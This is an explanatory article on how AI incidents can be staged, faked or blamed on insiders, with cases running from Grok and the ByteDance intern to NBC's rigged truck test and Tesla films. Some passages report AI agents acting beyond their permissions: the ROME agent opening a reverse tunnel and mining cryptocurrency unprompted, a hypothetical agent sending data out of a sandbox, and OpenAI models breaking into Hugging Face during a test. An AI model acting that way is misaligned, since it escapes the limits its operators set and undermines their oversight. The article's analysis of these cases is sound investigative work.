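# Staged AI incidents and insider sabotage: detecting them and protecting a programme

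## What it means to frame an AI project for an incident

Framing an AI project means making it, or someone who works on it, appear responsible for an incident they did not cause. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators permitted. AI safety mostly studies what systems do by themselves. Insider-threat work, an older branch of security, studies the damage people do with access that an organisation gave them. When something goes wrong at an AI company, the people in charge may not know at first whether the system acted by itself or an insider was responsible.

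### An invented example

Suppose a company is testing an agent, a language model that can run code and use software tools. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet. One night, someone using an engineer's account changes the sandbox's configuration. Forty minutes later, the agent sends data to a server outside the company. By morning, some people in the office are saying that the agent broke out, and others that the engineer let it out.

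There are more than two possibilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from deliberate misuse by people and from misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. That division is a good start, but it takes for granted that the event happened and that whoever reported it did so honestly. Without those assumptions, and with the human culprits split into insiders and outsiders, six explanations are left:

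1. The model's own behaviour. Nobody asked the agent to send anything, and it started the transfer itself. The configuration change was irrelevant, or it left open a route that the agent then found.
2. Honest human error. The engineer had a good reason for the change and got a setting wrong. The agent then did something routine, such as uploading a test report, and the sandbox failed to stop it.
3. Tampering by an insider. The engineer, or a colleague with access to her account, made the change in order to bring the transfer about.
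4. Interference by an outsider. A stranger took over the account, or planted instructions in material that the agent was reading.
5. Fabrication. No data left the building, and the log entry or screenshot that seems to record the transfer is a fake.
6. A contrived test presented as an ordinary failure. The data did leave, because someone had given the agent a task that called for it. That person then passed the result around without the task.

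The explanations can overlap. An engineer's mistake may open the route that a misbehaving agent uses. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also describes "collusive" threats, in which an insider works with an outsider.

The engineer's name in the log settles less than it seems to. It identifies an account, and leaves open who was using it and why. CISA revised its longer guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported, adding guidance on AI among other things. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief of the software vendor SailPoint, commented that when somebody uses legitimate credentials it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a simple mistake. (Booth would count AI agents as insiders too. Here the word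 means people: employees, interns, contractors, outside testers.)

Something close to the invented example has already happened, according to the people involved. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of an agent model called ROME on Alibaba Cloud servers. Early one morning, the cloud provider's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and patterns that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across separate runs, so the team matched the firewall's timestamps against its training records. Each time, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting those actions. In one instance it had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside that lets an external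 machine in, although no prompt had asked for tunnelling or mining.

The team first suspected honest error or outside interference, but repeated events led it to conclude that the model's own behaviour was the cause. The invented example has only one transfer and one forty-minute gap, which is much weaker evidence, and an investigator who blamed the engineer on that basis would be guessing.

Fabrication has also been alleged in a real case. After Google launched AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, people shared screenshots of absurd answers. In a post titled *AI Overviews*, Google said that many were fakes, and that summaries giving dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy or leaving dogs in cars "never appeared". The claim that these were fake rests on Google's word. Google conceded in the same post that other bad answers were real, including one about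 how many rocks to eat, which drew on a satirical article. It suggested that doubters run the searches themselves, but this was only a partial check because it had already made more than a dozen changes to the system.

A reported event can also be unreal without anyone intending to deceive. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the story of a simulated drone that "killed" its operator to a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment, which the Air Force had never run. The incident is disproved, and nothing indicates that Hamilton meant to frame anybody.

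### Blaming a saboteur who does not exist

A developer in trouble can blame a saboteur. If the real cause was an accident, a management failure or the system's own behaviour, that is a false sabotage claim, and the company in the example could make one under any of the six explanations. If the agent acted by itself, the company can still point to the engineer's account, which appears in the log forty minutes before the transfer. If she made a slip, the company can call it malice. It can present an outside break-in as an inside job, or disown a tester whose badly planned test it had approved. Somebody can lose their job over a fake log entry if managers believe it and look for a culprit. Even if an insider did tamper, the company may blame that person for too much, since the tampering doesn't explain why one account could make the change without review.

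Such a claim is hard to judge from outside, as the case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows. In May 2025 Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball and streaming services. Newsday (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had bypassed the company's code review. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had tried the chatbot herself and concluded that someone had hard-coded its answers, because they kept making nearly identical points, where chatbot output normally varies.

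Golbeck's observation is decent evidence that a person edited Grok's instructions, but it doesn't show whether that person had permission. xAI did not name the employee, and it had also blamed an employee in February, when Grok was under instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Insider tampering is therefore only an allegation by the company. One could reasonably suspect that xAI's sabotage claim was false, but there is no proof of that either. If employees could twice change a public chatbot's instructions without approval, though, the company's review was weak, which is a management failure in either case.

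### Who could gain

Resentment is the motive security agencies know best. CISA describes insiders who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or a dismissal. Someone like that may be satisfied with getting one colleague sacked and have no interest in bringing down a programme. In the invented example, suspicion falls on the account's owner straight away.

A rival would want to delay the project or make its investors nervous. A state might want the same things on a larger scale, stalling a foreign programme while its own caught up. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have to consider that insiders may be working for somebody else. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) covers an OpenAI engineer whom federal prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a room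 where executives met and briefed government officials. The case involves alleged spying rather than sabotage or framing, but an insider with the access to plant a recorder may also have the access to plant evidence.

A framer can hope to achieve more now that governments have begun to act against particular models. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Nothing suggests that a staged incident lay behind either decision, but they show that an official who is worried enough can quickly take a product off the market. Lawfare's Alan Rozenshtein argues that the export-control system has serious due-process problems. If he is right, a falsely accused developer could lack the protections it would need.

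Legislators also react to incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, which both companies confirm. Days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to throttle or shut down their systems, as Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported. A supporter of regulation could see from this what a staged incident might achieve. Some supporters do hope for "warning shots", smaller AI disasters that would win the argument for them, though hoping for a disaster is very different from staging one. Elmore (2025), who also supports regulation, calls this hope a fantasy of easy support in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* and argues against relying on it.

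Opponents of regulation have a less obvious motive to frame an AI project. A scare that turns out to be false when examined makes the next true warning easier to dismiss. An incident that embarrasses a developer that favours regulation would also weaken that developer as an advocate.

Looking dangerous does not always hurt a developer. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times for *‘Primarily a PR story’* that when OpenAI says its technology is dangerous, it implies that the technology is powerful and worth large investments. Thickstun was accusing OpenAI of seeking publicity, not of staging an incident. But if he is right about the incentive, a developer that admits its model misbehaved is not necessarily acting against its own interest. This is one reason to keep the ROME account labelled "alleged".

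### What framing is not

Framing overlaps with staging and sabotage. A staged incident is one that somebody deliberately causes or fakes and then presents as a genuine failure. Sabotage is deliberate, covert interference meant to damage a project's work or reputation. Staging an incident usually frames somebody, but framing doesn't require staging, because someone can knowingly blame the wrong engineer for a real accident. Sabotage doesn't have to frame anyone. For example, Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes ByteDance's claim that an intern "maliciously interfered" with model training. That claim is an allegation of sabotage whether or not anybody else was blamed.

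Red-teaming is the practice that superficially looks most like framing, because red-teamers cause failures on purpose, but they have authorisation and report how they caused them. If the invented transfer came from a red-team exercise, the test plan would show this, and the company would have no incident to explain unless the agent had gone beyond what the plan allowed.

A whistleblower discloses a fault rather than manufacturing one. The disclosure may break company rules, and CISA lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" among the harms an insider can do, so a hostile employer can easily label a whistleblower an insider threat. But someone who passes on genuine records of the transfer and honestly believes what they seem to show has not framed anyone, even if that belief turns out to be mistaken.

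Ordinary criticism can be harsh. In The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared the company to a chemical firm admiring a product that had eaten through its container. Both were arguing about how to describe an event that OpenAI itself had reported and who should answer for it, and neither invented evidence. A developer that treated such critics as saboteurs would itself be making a false claim of sabotage.

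Two harder cases test these lines.

In the first, a researcher discovers that the agent will leak data if she pushes it in one peculiar way. She publishes the leak but leaves out the pushing, and lets readers think that it happened in normal use. The company is responsible for the flaw, but the failure in normal use never took place. This is therefore a staged incident, and it frames the project for the part that she made up. If she had published her method, the same leak would have been useful research. Google made a related complaint about the question about eating rocks, saying that practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread, and that some searches seemed designed to produce errors. But readers who can see that question can judge how contrived it is, while the researcher's readers can't judge the leak because she hid how she produced it.

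In the second case, an employee notices a hole in the sandbox, says nothing, and waits for the agent to find it, because he has been telling everyone that the project is careless. He has not changed any settings or forged any records. CISA's definition of sabotage includes deliberate "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures" that is meant to harm. Its definition of negligence also covers people who know the rules and ignore them, even by skipping security patches. His omission could therefore be either, depending on his purpose. If fixing or reporting the hole was his job and he hid it so that the project would suffer, he committed sabotage. He also framed his colleagues to the extent that they now appear to have ignored a danger he hid from them. If he reported the hole and his managers did nothing, the failure is theirs and he is not a saboteur. An investigator therefore has to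 find out early whom he told, and when.

### What the public record holds

No public case proves that a staged incident brought down a frontier AI programme. The partial cases are interference with training at ByteDance and an edit to Grok's instructions (both as described by the companies themselves), some fake screenshots, and reports of a drone test that never took place. None of them combines a deliberately faked incident, a programme that was blamed for it, and serious damage to that programme as a result.

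The absence of documented cases is only weak evidence that framing does not happen, because a successful framing would appear in the record as an ordinary AI failure, and companies have reasons to settle insider cases quietly. That absence is also no reason to assume that sabotage caused the next incident.

Since so much rests on one party's word, every case needs one of four labels:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
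|---|---|---|
| Proven | A court or an investigator with access to the records has confirmed the claim, or parties with opposed interests agree on it | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face |
| Alleged | One party asserts it and nobody independent has confirmed it | An xAI employee changed Grok's instructions without permission |
| Disputed | Someone in a position to know contradicts it, and the evidence does not settle the matter | A foreign link in the OpenAI recorder case, which the engineer's lawyer denies |
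| Disproved | The evidence shows that the event, or its supposed cause, was not real | The Air Force drone that "killed" its operator |

Each label applies to a single claim, so one case can have several labels. In the recorder case, it is alleged that the engineer planted the device, and the foreign link is disputed. In the invented example, a firewall record and the outside server's records might together prove that the data left, but it would still be only alleged that the engineer arranged it.

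## Failures staged or allegedly staged by competitors and critics

The best-documented case of a rigged product test involves pickup trucks and a television network. It predates modern AI, but both sides eventually agreed on the main fact, and the investigators explained how they found it. Later disputes, including those over Tesla's driver-assistance software, are less clear.

### NBC and the General Motors trucks

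On 17 November 1992, *Dateline NBC* broadcast a 15-minute segment about General Motors (GM) pickups from 1973 to 1987. Critics said the trucks were prone to fire because their fuel tanks sat on the sides, outside the frame. About a minute of the segment showed test crashes. In one, a car hit the side of a pickup and a fire broke out. NBC did not tell viewers that the testers had mounted igniters under the truck.

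NBC wanted the pictures. Two outside lawyers whom the network later hired concluded that filming a fire had mattered to the *Dateline* team at least as much as proving the trucks defective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Crash Has Impact on Viewers*. GM also accused the safety consultants involved of having a financial interest, because they often testified in car-safety cases. But GM had its own reasons to attack the film. Five days before it sued NBC, an Atlanta jury had ordered it to pay $105.2 million to the parents of a teenager who died in one of these trucks. (GM said it had decided to sue before the verdict.)

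*GM Charges NBC Rigged Test Crash* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) covers a press conference at which Harry Pearce, GM's general counsel, described the company's investigation. GM asked to inspect the vehicles right after the broadcast, but NBC refused and said they had gone to the junkyard. In January an Indiana journalist told GM about a possible deception. GM then searched junkyards around the test site and found the trucks, with their fuel tanks missing. It also interviewed firefighters and sheriff's deputies who had been at the test, and collected photographs and videotape. The back of one pickup contained a used cartridge from a device for launching toy rockets. Enhanced images showed two such devices under the truck, and GM concluded that the testers had set them off before the car hit.

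GM also got access to the tanks through a court order and had them X-rayed. The X-rays showed no holes, although NBC had told viewers that a tank was punctured. GM's experts estimated from the tape that the cars were travelling at 39 and 47 miles per hour, while NBC had reported 30 and 40.

GM sued on 8 February 1993. NBC called its broadcast "fair and accurate" that day but apologised on air the next evening. The Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit* reported that NBC admitted using the devices to make sure a fire would start if fuel leaked. NBC paid GM $2 million, according to the Holmes Report's *GM fights back against explosive media coverage* (1993).

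The hidden igniters are proven, because two parties with opposed interests agree about them, but the cause of the fire is disputed. NBC's consultants told the lawyers that a broken headlamp had ignited fuel that spilled when the tank's cap came off. Goodale (1993) quotes their report in *Communications and Media Law*. Whether NBC framed the truck for this fire depends partly on what started it.

Intent is also unclear. The lawyers interviewed more than 50 people and found "lapsed judgment" but no evidence that *Dateline* set out to mislead the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Finds Rigged Crash Violated Rules* (1993). They were working for NBC, which is a reason for some caution, and NBC's apology conceded that staff had known about the devices before the broadcast. Three producers resigned over the incident. Still, the lawyers' account is believable, because a team that badly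 wants a striking film and trusts its consultants can produce a rigged test without anyone planning a fraud.

None of this showed that the trucks were safe. Federal regulators were still deciding whether to recall 4.7 million of them, and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, blamed the design for 300 deaths. Mother Jones (1998) wrote that the tanks had caused far more burn deaths than Ford's notorious Pinto, and that GM had avoided a recall by making a deal with the Clinton administration. The trucks' critics may well have had a good case, and NBC made it harder for them to argue.

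### Samsung and LG

In 2014 Samsung, citing surveillance video, accused executives of its competitor LG of breaking the door hinges on Samsung washing machines in Germany around the time of a Berlin trade fair. ITPro's *LG execs charged with "damaging" Samsung washing machines* reports that South Korean prosecutors charged Jo Seong-jin, the head of LG's appliance business, with damaging four machines, defamation and obstruction of business. LG replied that its people had been looking at the competition and had done nothing wrong, and it released its own edited version of the security footage.

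Either company could have gained. A loose door makes a machine look badly made, which would help LG, but Samsung would benefit if customers believed a rival had loosened it.

The two companies agreed in March 2015 to end all their legal disputes, Fortune (2015) reported. But the criminal case continued, and later that year the Seoul Central District Court acquitted Jo. According to NDTV (2015), the court held that prosecutors had failed to prove that he broke the machines or meant to. It is hard to tell from video of a man handling a door whether the hinge was sound before he touched it, and harder to tell what he intended.

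Sabotage by LG is disputed, and the acquittal leaves it unproven. But the acquittal does not show that Samsung invented the damage. Samsung may have had broken machines, seen the footage and honestly drawn a conclusion that the evidence could not support. Outsiders would find that hard to distinguish from a deliberately false claim of sabotage.

### The Dawn Project's films of Tesla cars

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both require an attentive driver. The Dawn Project, a campaign group, publishes films of Teslas on FSD hitting child-sized dummies. Dan O'Dowd founded and funds the group. He also runs Green Hills Software, which *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) describes as a competitor in the self-driving field.

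O'Dowd could plausibly gain if Tesla's reputation fell, but he has campaigned openly. He took out a full-page newspaper advertisement calling for a ban on FSD and paid for another advertisement during the Super Bowl. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had spent $10 million on the campaign by August 2023 (*Watch this giant teddy bear 'drive' a Tesla*, 2023).

The group's August 2022 film showed a Model 3 striking a stationary dummy three times. Viewers noticed that the icon that appears when FSD is running was missing from shots of the car's central screen, and that the speed did not match the instructions the group had published for repeating the test. The car website Electrek concluded that FSD had never been on, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the film a "scam video". Fortune (2022), citing the Washington Post, reported that Tesla's lawyers relied on Electrek's argument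 when they demanded that the group take the film down.

The Dawn Project then released raw footage from inside the car, in which the screen did appear to show FSD running. The driver also signed an affidavit saying that it was, but this counts for less than the footage because the driver was the group's own.

Tesla owners also filmed their own tests with dummies. Some cars avoided the dummy and others hit it. O'Dowd says he invited Tesla, Musk and two regulators to repeat his tests or send engineers to look for tricks, and that nobody accepted. John Bernal, a former Tesla employee, repeated one of the tests in his own car on a private road, with a giant teddy bear in the driver's seat, weighted so that the car treated it as a person. The car hit the dummy. This is useful support for O'Dowd's results but not an independent replication, because a Dawn Project driver sat beside the bear and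 Bernal says Tesla had fired him for posting critical videos.

In June 2025 the group drove a new Model Y past a stopped school bus eight times, and the car hit the dummy every time. Dnistran (2025) pointed out in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* that the car had braked to a full stop from about 20 miles per hour, but too late. Some critics said that no human driver could have stopped in time either, which is a fair objection to the test's design but not a claim that the film was faked.

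The charge that the Dawn Project faked its 2022 film of a Tesla hitting dummies is disputed, and the raw footage is evidence against the charge. Other owners' results show that some Teslas do hit such dummies, but not how often, because owners choose which runs to post.

### Mark Rober's painted wall

Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?* in March 2025. He compared a Tesla on Autopilot, which relies only on cameras, with a Lexus that had lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Both cars reacted in time when a dummy child ran out. The Lexus did better in very heavy artificial fog and rain. In the best-known scene, the Lexus stopped before a wall painted to look like the road ahead, while the Tesla drove through it.

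The lidar company Luminar, which had supplied the Lexus, was the most obvious beneficiary of the video. Its shares rose 65% in the following week, according to Electrek's *Everyone's missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR*, which attributed the rise to the sudden attention on a small company. *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* (Hawkins, 2025) noted that Luminar promoted the video on its website and then removed it. The YouTuber Kevin Paffrath alleged that Luminar was paying Rober. In his notes to the video, Rober thanked the company for lending the car and said that "no compensation was given". There is no public proof of payment, though the loan was itself a benefit, if a much smaller one.

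Critics also claimed that Autopilot was off when the car hit the wall. Rober posted what he called raw footage, which shows the system running a few seconds before the crash. Tangermann reported in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* that it switched off 17 frames before impact, which is less than a second at ordinary frame rates, and that Rober said his feet had not touched the pedals. American regulators had already found the same behaviour in 16 real crashes, where Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. So in an honest test, one would expect a screenshot from that last moment to show no Autopilot display.

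Rober switches on Autopilot at 39 miles per hour in the published video but at 42 in the raw footage. He had filmed several takes, as is normal on YouTube, so the raw footage does not fully establish what happened in the take that viewers saw.

*Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes how Kyle Paul repeated the wall test with FSD on. His Model Y, which had Tesla's older computer, failed every run, and he had to brake himself. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped every time. These results make it hard to believe that Rober needed to fake his crash, and the allegation that he did remains unproven and is weak. They also show that his video's title was too broad. Rober said at the start of the video that he was using Autopilot, but many viewers probably thought the result applied to every Tesla.

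### Fabricated stories about Chinese car makers

People can also attack a product without running a test. In March 2026 Shanghai police announced a case against two people, surnamed Liang and Guo, who had run more than 4,000 social media accounts from five computers and three virtual servers. They used AI tools to rewrite existing articles and could produce more than 100 pieces in five minutes. They published about 700,000 pieces, which drew 80 million views, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Car makers including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo complained to police about false reports of falling sales.

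Police said the pair had confessed to doing this for traffic income. Their profit of a little over 80,000 yuan, about a tenth of a yuan per article, is consistent with that, because a competitor would probably have had to pay more for a smear campaign. Police were still investigating whether any "upstream companies" were involved.

An earlier case in the city of Yantai involved more money. Deep News' *Xiaomi, Huawei, and Li Auto Report Cases* (2025) reported that police there arrested 12 people, shut down more than 8,000 accounts and seized over a million yuan. That sum is more consistent with a paying customer, but it isn't enough to establish who that would be.

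Other fabrications came closer to staged AI incidents. In August 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of online rumours about companies, and 66wz's *编造智驾事故、AI生成假车祸视频？* (2026) reprinted the notice. Three men had invented crashes by automated-driving systems, including one that supposedly killed a child. Two had used AI tools to make fake videos of car crashes. Police attributed ten of the cases to a wish for attention and the other four to people venting their feelings. They did not name a competitor as the sponsor of any case.

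Police also punished a man for falsely claiming that a company had used AI-generated video to pin its own car's accident on other firms. In other words, he had made up a framing. Two others had claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated, which police said was untrue. Once people know that fakes are cheap, they can dismiss a genuine video as easily as they can forge one. (The same is true of forged chatbot outputs.)

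Li Xiang, the founder of Li Auto, accused Dongfeng Nissan employees of mass-producing fake accounts to attack two of his company's models. A Dongfeng Nissan executive disputed this, saying the brand had always kept to industry standards, according to Rambler's *Nissan обвинили в дискредитации популярного китайского бренда*. VnExpress' *Trung Quốc vạch trần mạng lưới bôi nhọ xe điện* reported that China's state broadcaster CCTV, without settling any particular case, said some car makers spread negative material about rivals and some influencers charge more for negative posts than for ordinary advertising.

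Police with access to the accounts and computers have confirmed the Shanghai fabrications, so these meet the standard for "proven". The label deserves less confidence here than in the NBC case, because the public has only the police account of the evidence and the confessions. Chinese authorities also say openly that they aim to protect companies' reputations. Tesla has sued critics and customers in China, and Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla is suing critics and customers in China alike*, argued that Tesla's ties to the government give it an advantage. Someone punished for spreading a rumour about a car may therefore have made it up, or may have had a real complaint that the company disliked.

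### States as competitors

Governments also compete over AI, and their methods need not involve publicity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state which tries to gain a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Rivals could start with spying, move on to covert interference, possibly through insiders, and eventually attack data centres openly. The argument is based on what states have reason to do, and doesn't document a case of a state sabotaging an AI project.

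Sabotage of this kind is meant to slow a rival down, whereas framing is meant to discredit it. A saboteur who only wants delay can succeed without anyone outside the company hearing about it, for example if a training run produces a disappointing model and the engineers blame their own code. Framing works only if the failure becomes public and the public blames the project.

Deterrence and framing also differ in how much the attacker can reveal. Deterrence works only if a government knows that its rivals can and would interfere, so a state may want its capacity for sabotage to be widely known. Framing fails once people know who did it, so a framer would prefer that nobody suspect an attacker or, failing that, that the evidence point to someone else, as in false-flag cyberattacks.

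If interference makes a model behave dangerously in front of customers, the developer loses both time and trust, and an investigator may never learn which loss the attacker wanted more. The developer can recover lost training by returning to an earlier copy of the model, but it can restore its reputation only by showing outsiders what happened.

### Signs of a rigged demonstration

Undisclosed funding is the sign people look for first, but it settled little in the filmed tests, where NBC, O'Dowd and Rober all published under their own names. The arguments there were about less direct interests, such as the consultants' work as witnesses and Luminar's loan of a car. It therefore helps to ask who supplied the equipment and who chose the experts, as well as who paid. A tester's stake in the result does not prove that the test was rigged, since the people most willing to spend money looking for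 a fault are often those who would profit from finding one. Undisclosed funding matters more in the Chinese cases, because thousands of fake accounts can completely hide who paid for them.

Withholding raw footage is a stronger warning sign, especially if the tester keeps withholding it after a specific challenge. O'Dowd and Rober soon released theirs. NBC refused GM access to the trucks, so GM had to search junkyards and go to court to examine them. A tester should release the recording of the same run that the public saw, along with the runs that failed. The same standard applies to anyone defending the product, so LG's edited security footage deserved as much suspicion as edited footage from an accuser.

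Undisclosed test conditions come closest to the deception itself. One defender of the NBC test said that igniters had been accepted practice in fuel-tank tests for years. If so, NBC could have disclosed them. Instead, it let viewers believe that the collision alone had caused the fire. But omissions can be innocent. For example, the mismatched screen in the Dawn Project's film seems to have come from careless editing.

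Failure to replicate is the easiest of these signs to misread. Kyle Paul's Cybertruck stopped at the wall and his Model Y did not, so somebody who had tried only the Cybertruck might have called Rober a fraud. A different result counts against the original tester only if the repeat used the same hardware, software version and settings. A successful repeat is evidence about the product, but it is little evidence about how the first film was made. GM's trucks could burn in real collisions, but the filmed test still used igniters.

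## Insiders who tamper with research and training

An insider can interfere with a product while it is still being built, whereas rivals and critics mostly have to work on the finished version. Experiments fail constantly during development, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. The best-known AI case happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. For two years the public had little evidence beyond the company's own account, until the former intern it had accused admitted part of the sabotage in October 2026.

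### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu, a Peking University student, was an intern at ByteDance for three years and worked in its commercialisation technology team. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* describes an internal notice of 5 November 2024, in which the company alleged that Tian had altered code in June and July to disrupt a research project's model training because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

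ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but commented publicly only in October, after a message about the case had spread on WeChat. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) reports claims that the attack had hit more than 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said that its online services and commercial projects had not suffered.

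The rumours of greater damage are probably false. Although the company had an obvious reason to play down the damage, it also had reason to count every loss when it sued Tian, and it asked for only 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* pointed out that it is unusual in China for a company to sue an intern, and for so much. ByteDance had already reported Tian to two business-integrity associations and to his university. It sued because he repeatedly denied wrongdoing, according to Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. A company insider told Yicai, a financial news service, that Tian had blamed another intern and had complained to the police about defamation. If Tian knew that he was responsible, he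 was framing that intern, but the word of one unnamed insider at the company suing him is not enough to establish this.

In December 2024, while the lawsuit was pending, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave a best-paper award to image-generation research by ByteDance and Peking University. Tian was the first author (Shine, *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle*). The award is a reason not to assume that saboteurs are always failing employees whom managers already distrust.

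By October 2026, Tian had founded a start-up and raised nearly $30 million. That month, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) that the first court had ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract but had rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October.

ByteDance's losses may have been large even though the court rejected the larger claim. According to TechNode, legal experts had told the Chinese press that 8 million yuan was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. The court may have objected to the claim's legal basis rather than its arithmetic. It is also slightly unclear whether the 500,000 yuan penalty included Tian's wages. Tian said on a podcast that it equalled his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal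 costs. However, *挑战李飞飞*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of an interview he gave to Bloomberg, describes the loss of his wages as an additional penalty.

In those interviews Tian admitted that he had stopped another intern's programs. He said he was retaliating because the other intern had been shutting down people's programs and the team's managers had done nothing. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes him as saying that he intervened about five times in about ten days and that "poisoning" is the wrong word for it. He denied wanting the computing power for himself.

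Tian's former colleagues replied with a document of more than ten thousand Chinese characters, which three of them signed. They allege that he interfered for four months with LlamaGen, a small intern-led study that used no more than 100 GPUs, and Goku, a video-generation project that ByteDance began to favour in April 2024. They also allege that the model Tian showed colleagues as his own project's result was really PixArt, which anyone could download. ByteDance and Tian had not responded to the new claims when 凤凰网 published its article.

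By the colleagues' account, the team spent much of May, June and July looking for a fault in Goku. When a few machines out of many malfunction, the cause may be a broken chip, bad data, a wrong setting or a bug. The problems also recurred unpredictably, so when a run went well after a repair, nobody could be sure that the repair had helped. On 30 July a team member examining another failed run happened to notice strange edits to standard training software on one machine. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. A day later the team found suspicious code in Tian's personal directory. The colleagues add that he had been attending their debugging meetings, where he could have heard what they suspected.

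Tian's interference is now proven, because he and ByteDance agree that it happened. How long it lasted, how much damage it did and what he wanted are disputed, and the charge about the substituted model is unproven.

Neither ten days nor four months is a reliable figure. Tian benefits from a low figure, particularly while he is raising money. His colleagues may have had a motive to exaggerate, since they were the victims and addressed part of their document to his investors. They could also have overestimated by mistake, because large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and a team that has caught a saboteur will be tempted to blame him for every fault it never explained. They say the code in his directory matches the earlier problems. If ByteDance kept those files and the training logs, an independent engineer could check which failures the code would have caused.

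### A spiked bottle in Michigan

Heather Ames, a graduate student in a cancer laboratory at the University of Michigan, used a refrigerator that anyone in the laboratory could open, so she had no equivalent of the ByteDance team's login records. Brendan Maher told her story in *Research integrity: Sabotage!* (*Nature*, 2010).

From December 2009, Ames's Western blots, a routine test for particular proteins, kept coming out wrong. Proteins appeared in the wrong places, as though she had mixed up her samples. That is an easy mistake to make, so she first blamed herself. She grew suspicious when the errors continued, but for weeks carelessness could have explained all the evidence she had.

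On 28 February 2010 Ames found her cells coming off the plate. The bottle of culture medium, the liquid that feeds the cells, smelled strongly of alcohol. Unlike swapped samples, this could not be explained as her own mistake, so she took it as proof that somebody was interfering.

Ames's supervisor, Theodora Ross, agreed that the medium smelled wrong but did not know what to make of it. Some of the people Ross consulted thought that Ames was having a difficult time and looking for someone to blame. After more medium turned up with alcohol in it, university officials called the campus police. The police interrogated Ames twice and gave her a lie-detector test before they investigated anyone else.

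In April they hid two cameras in the laboratory, one above the refrigerator. The next day Ames found alcohol in her medium again. The recording showed Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory, going to the refrigerator with a spray bottle of ethanol and rummaging inside for 46 seconds.

Bhrigu had his back to the camera, so the recording did not show him spiking the bottle. It was still much stronger evidence than the surveillance video in the Samsung and LG dispute, because Ames had used her medium the day before and the police could see who had gone near it since. Bhrigu confessed when an officer told him about the cameras.

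Bhrigu said he had felt "internal pressure" and wanted to slow Ames down. He admitted that he had been tampering since February but denied any part in the earlier incidents. He pleaded guilty to malicious destruction of personal property, and a judge sentenced him to probation and ordered him to pay about $8,800 for materials.

The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, found in 2011 that Bhrigu had committed research misconduct by tampering with five of the protein experiments, switching the labels on four dishes of cells and adding ethanol to the medium. He agreed to a three-year exclusion from federal funding. The federal definition of falsification includes manipulating materials in one's own or someone else's research so that the research record is inaccurate. If the ethanol had gone undetected, Ames could have published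 false results in good faith.

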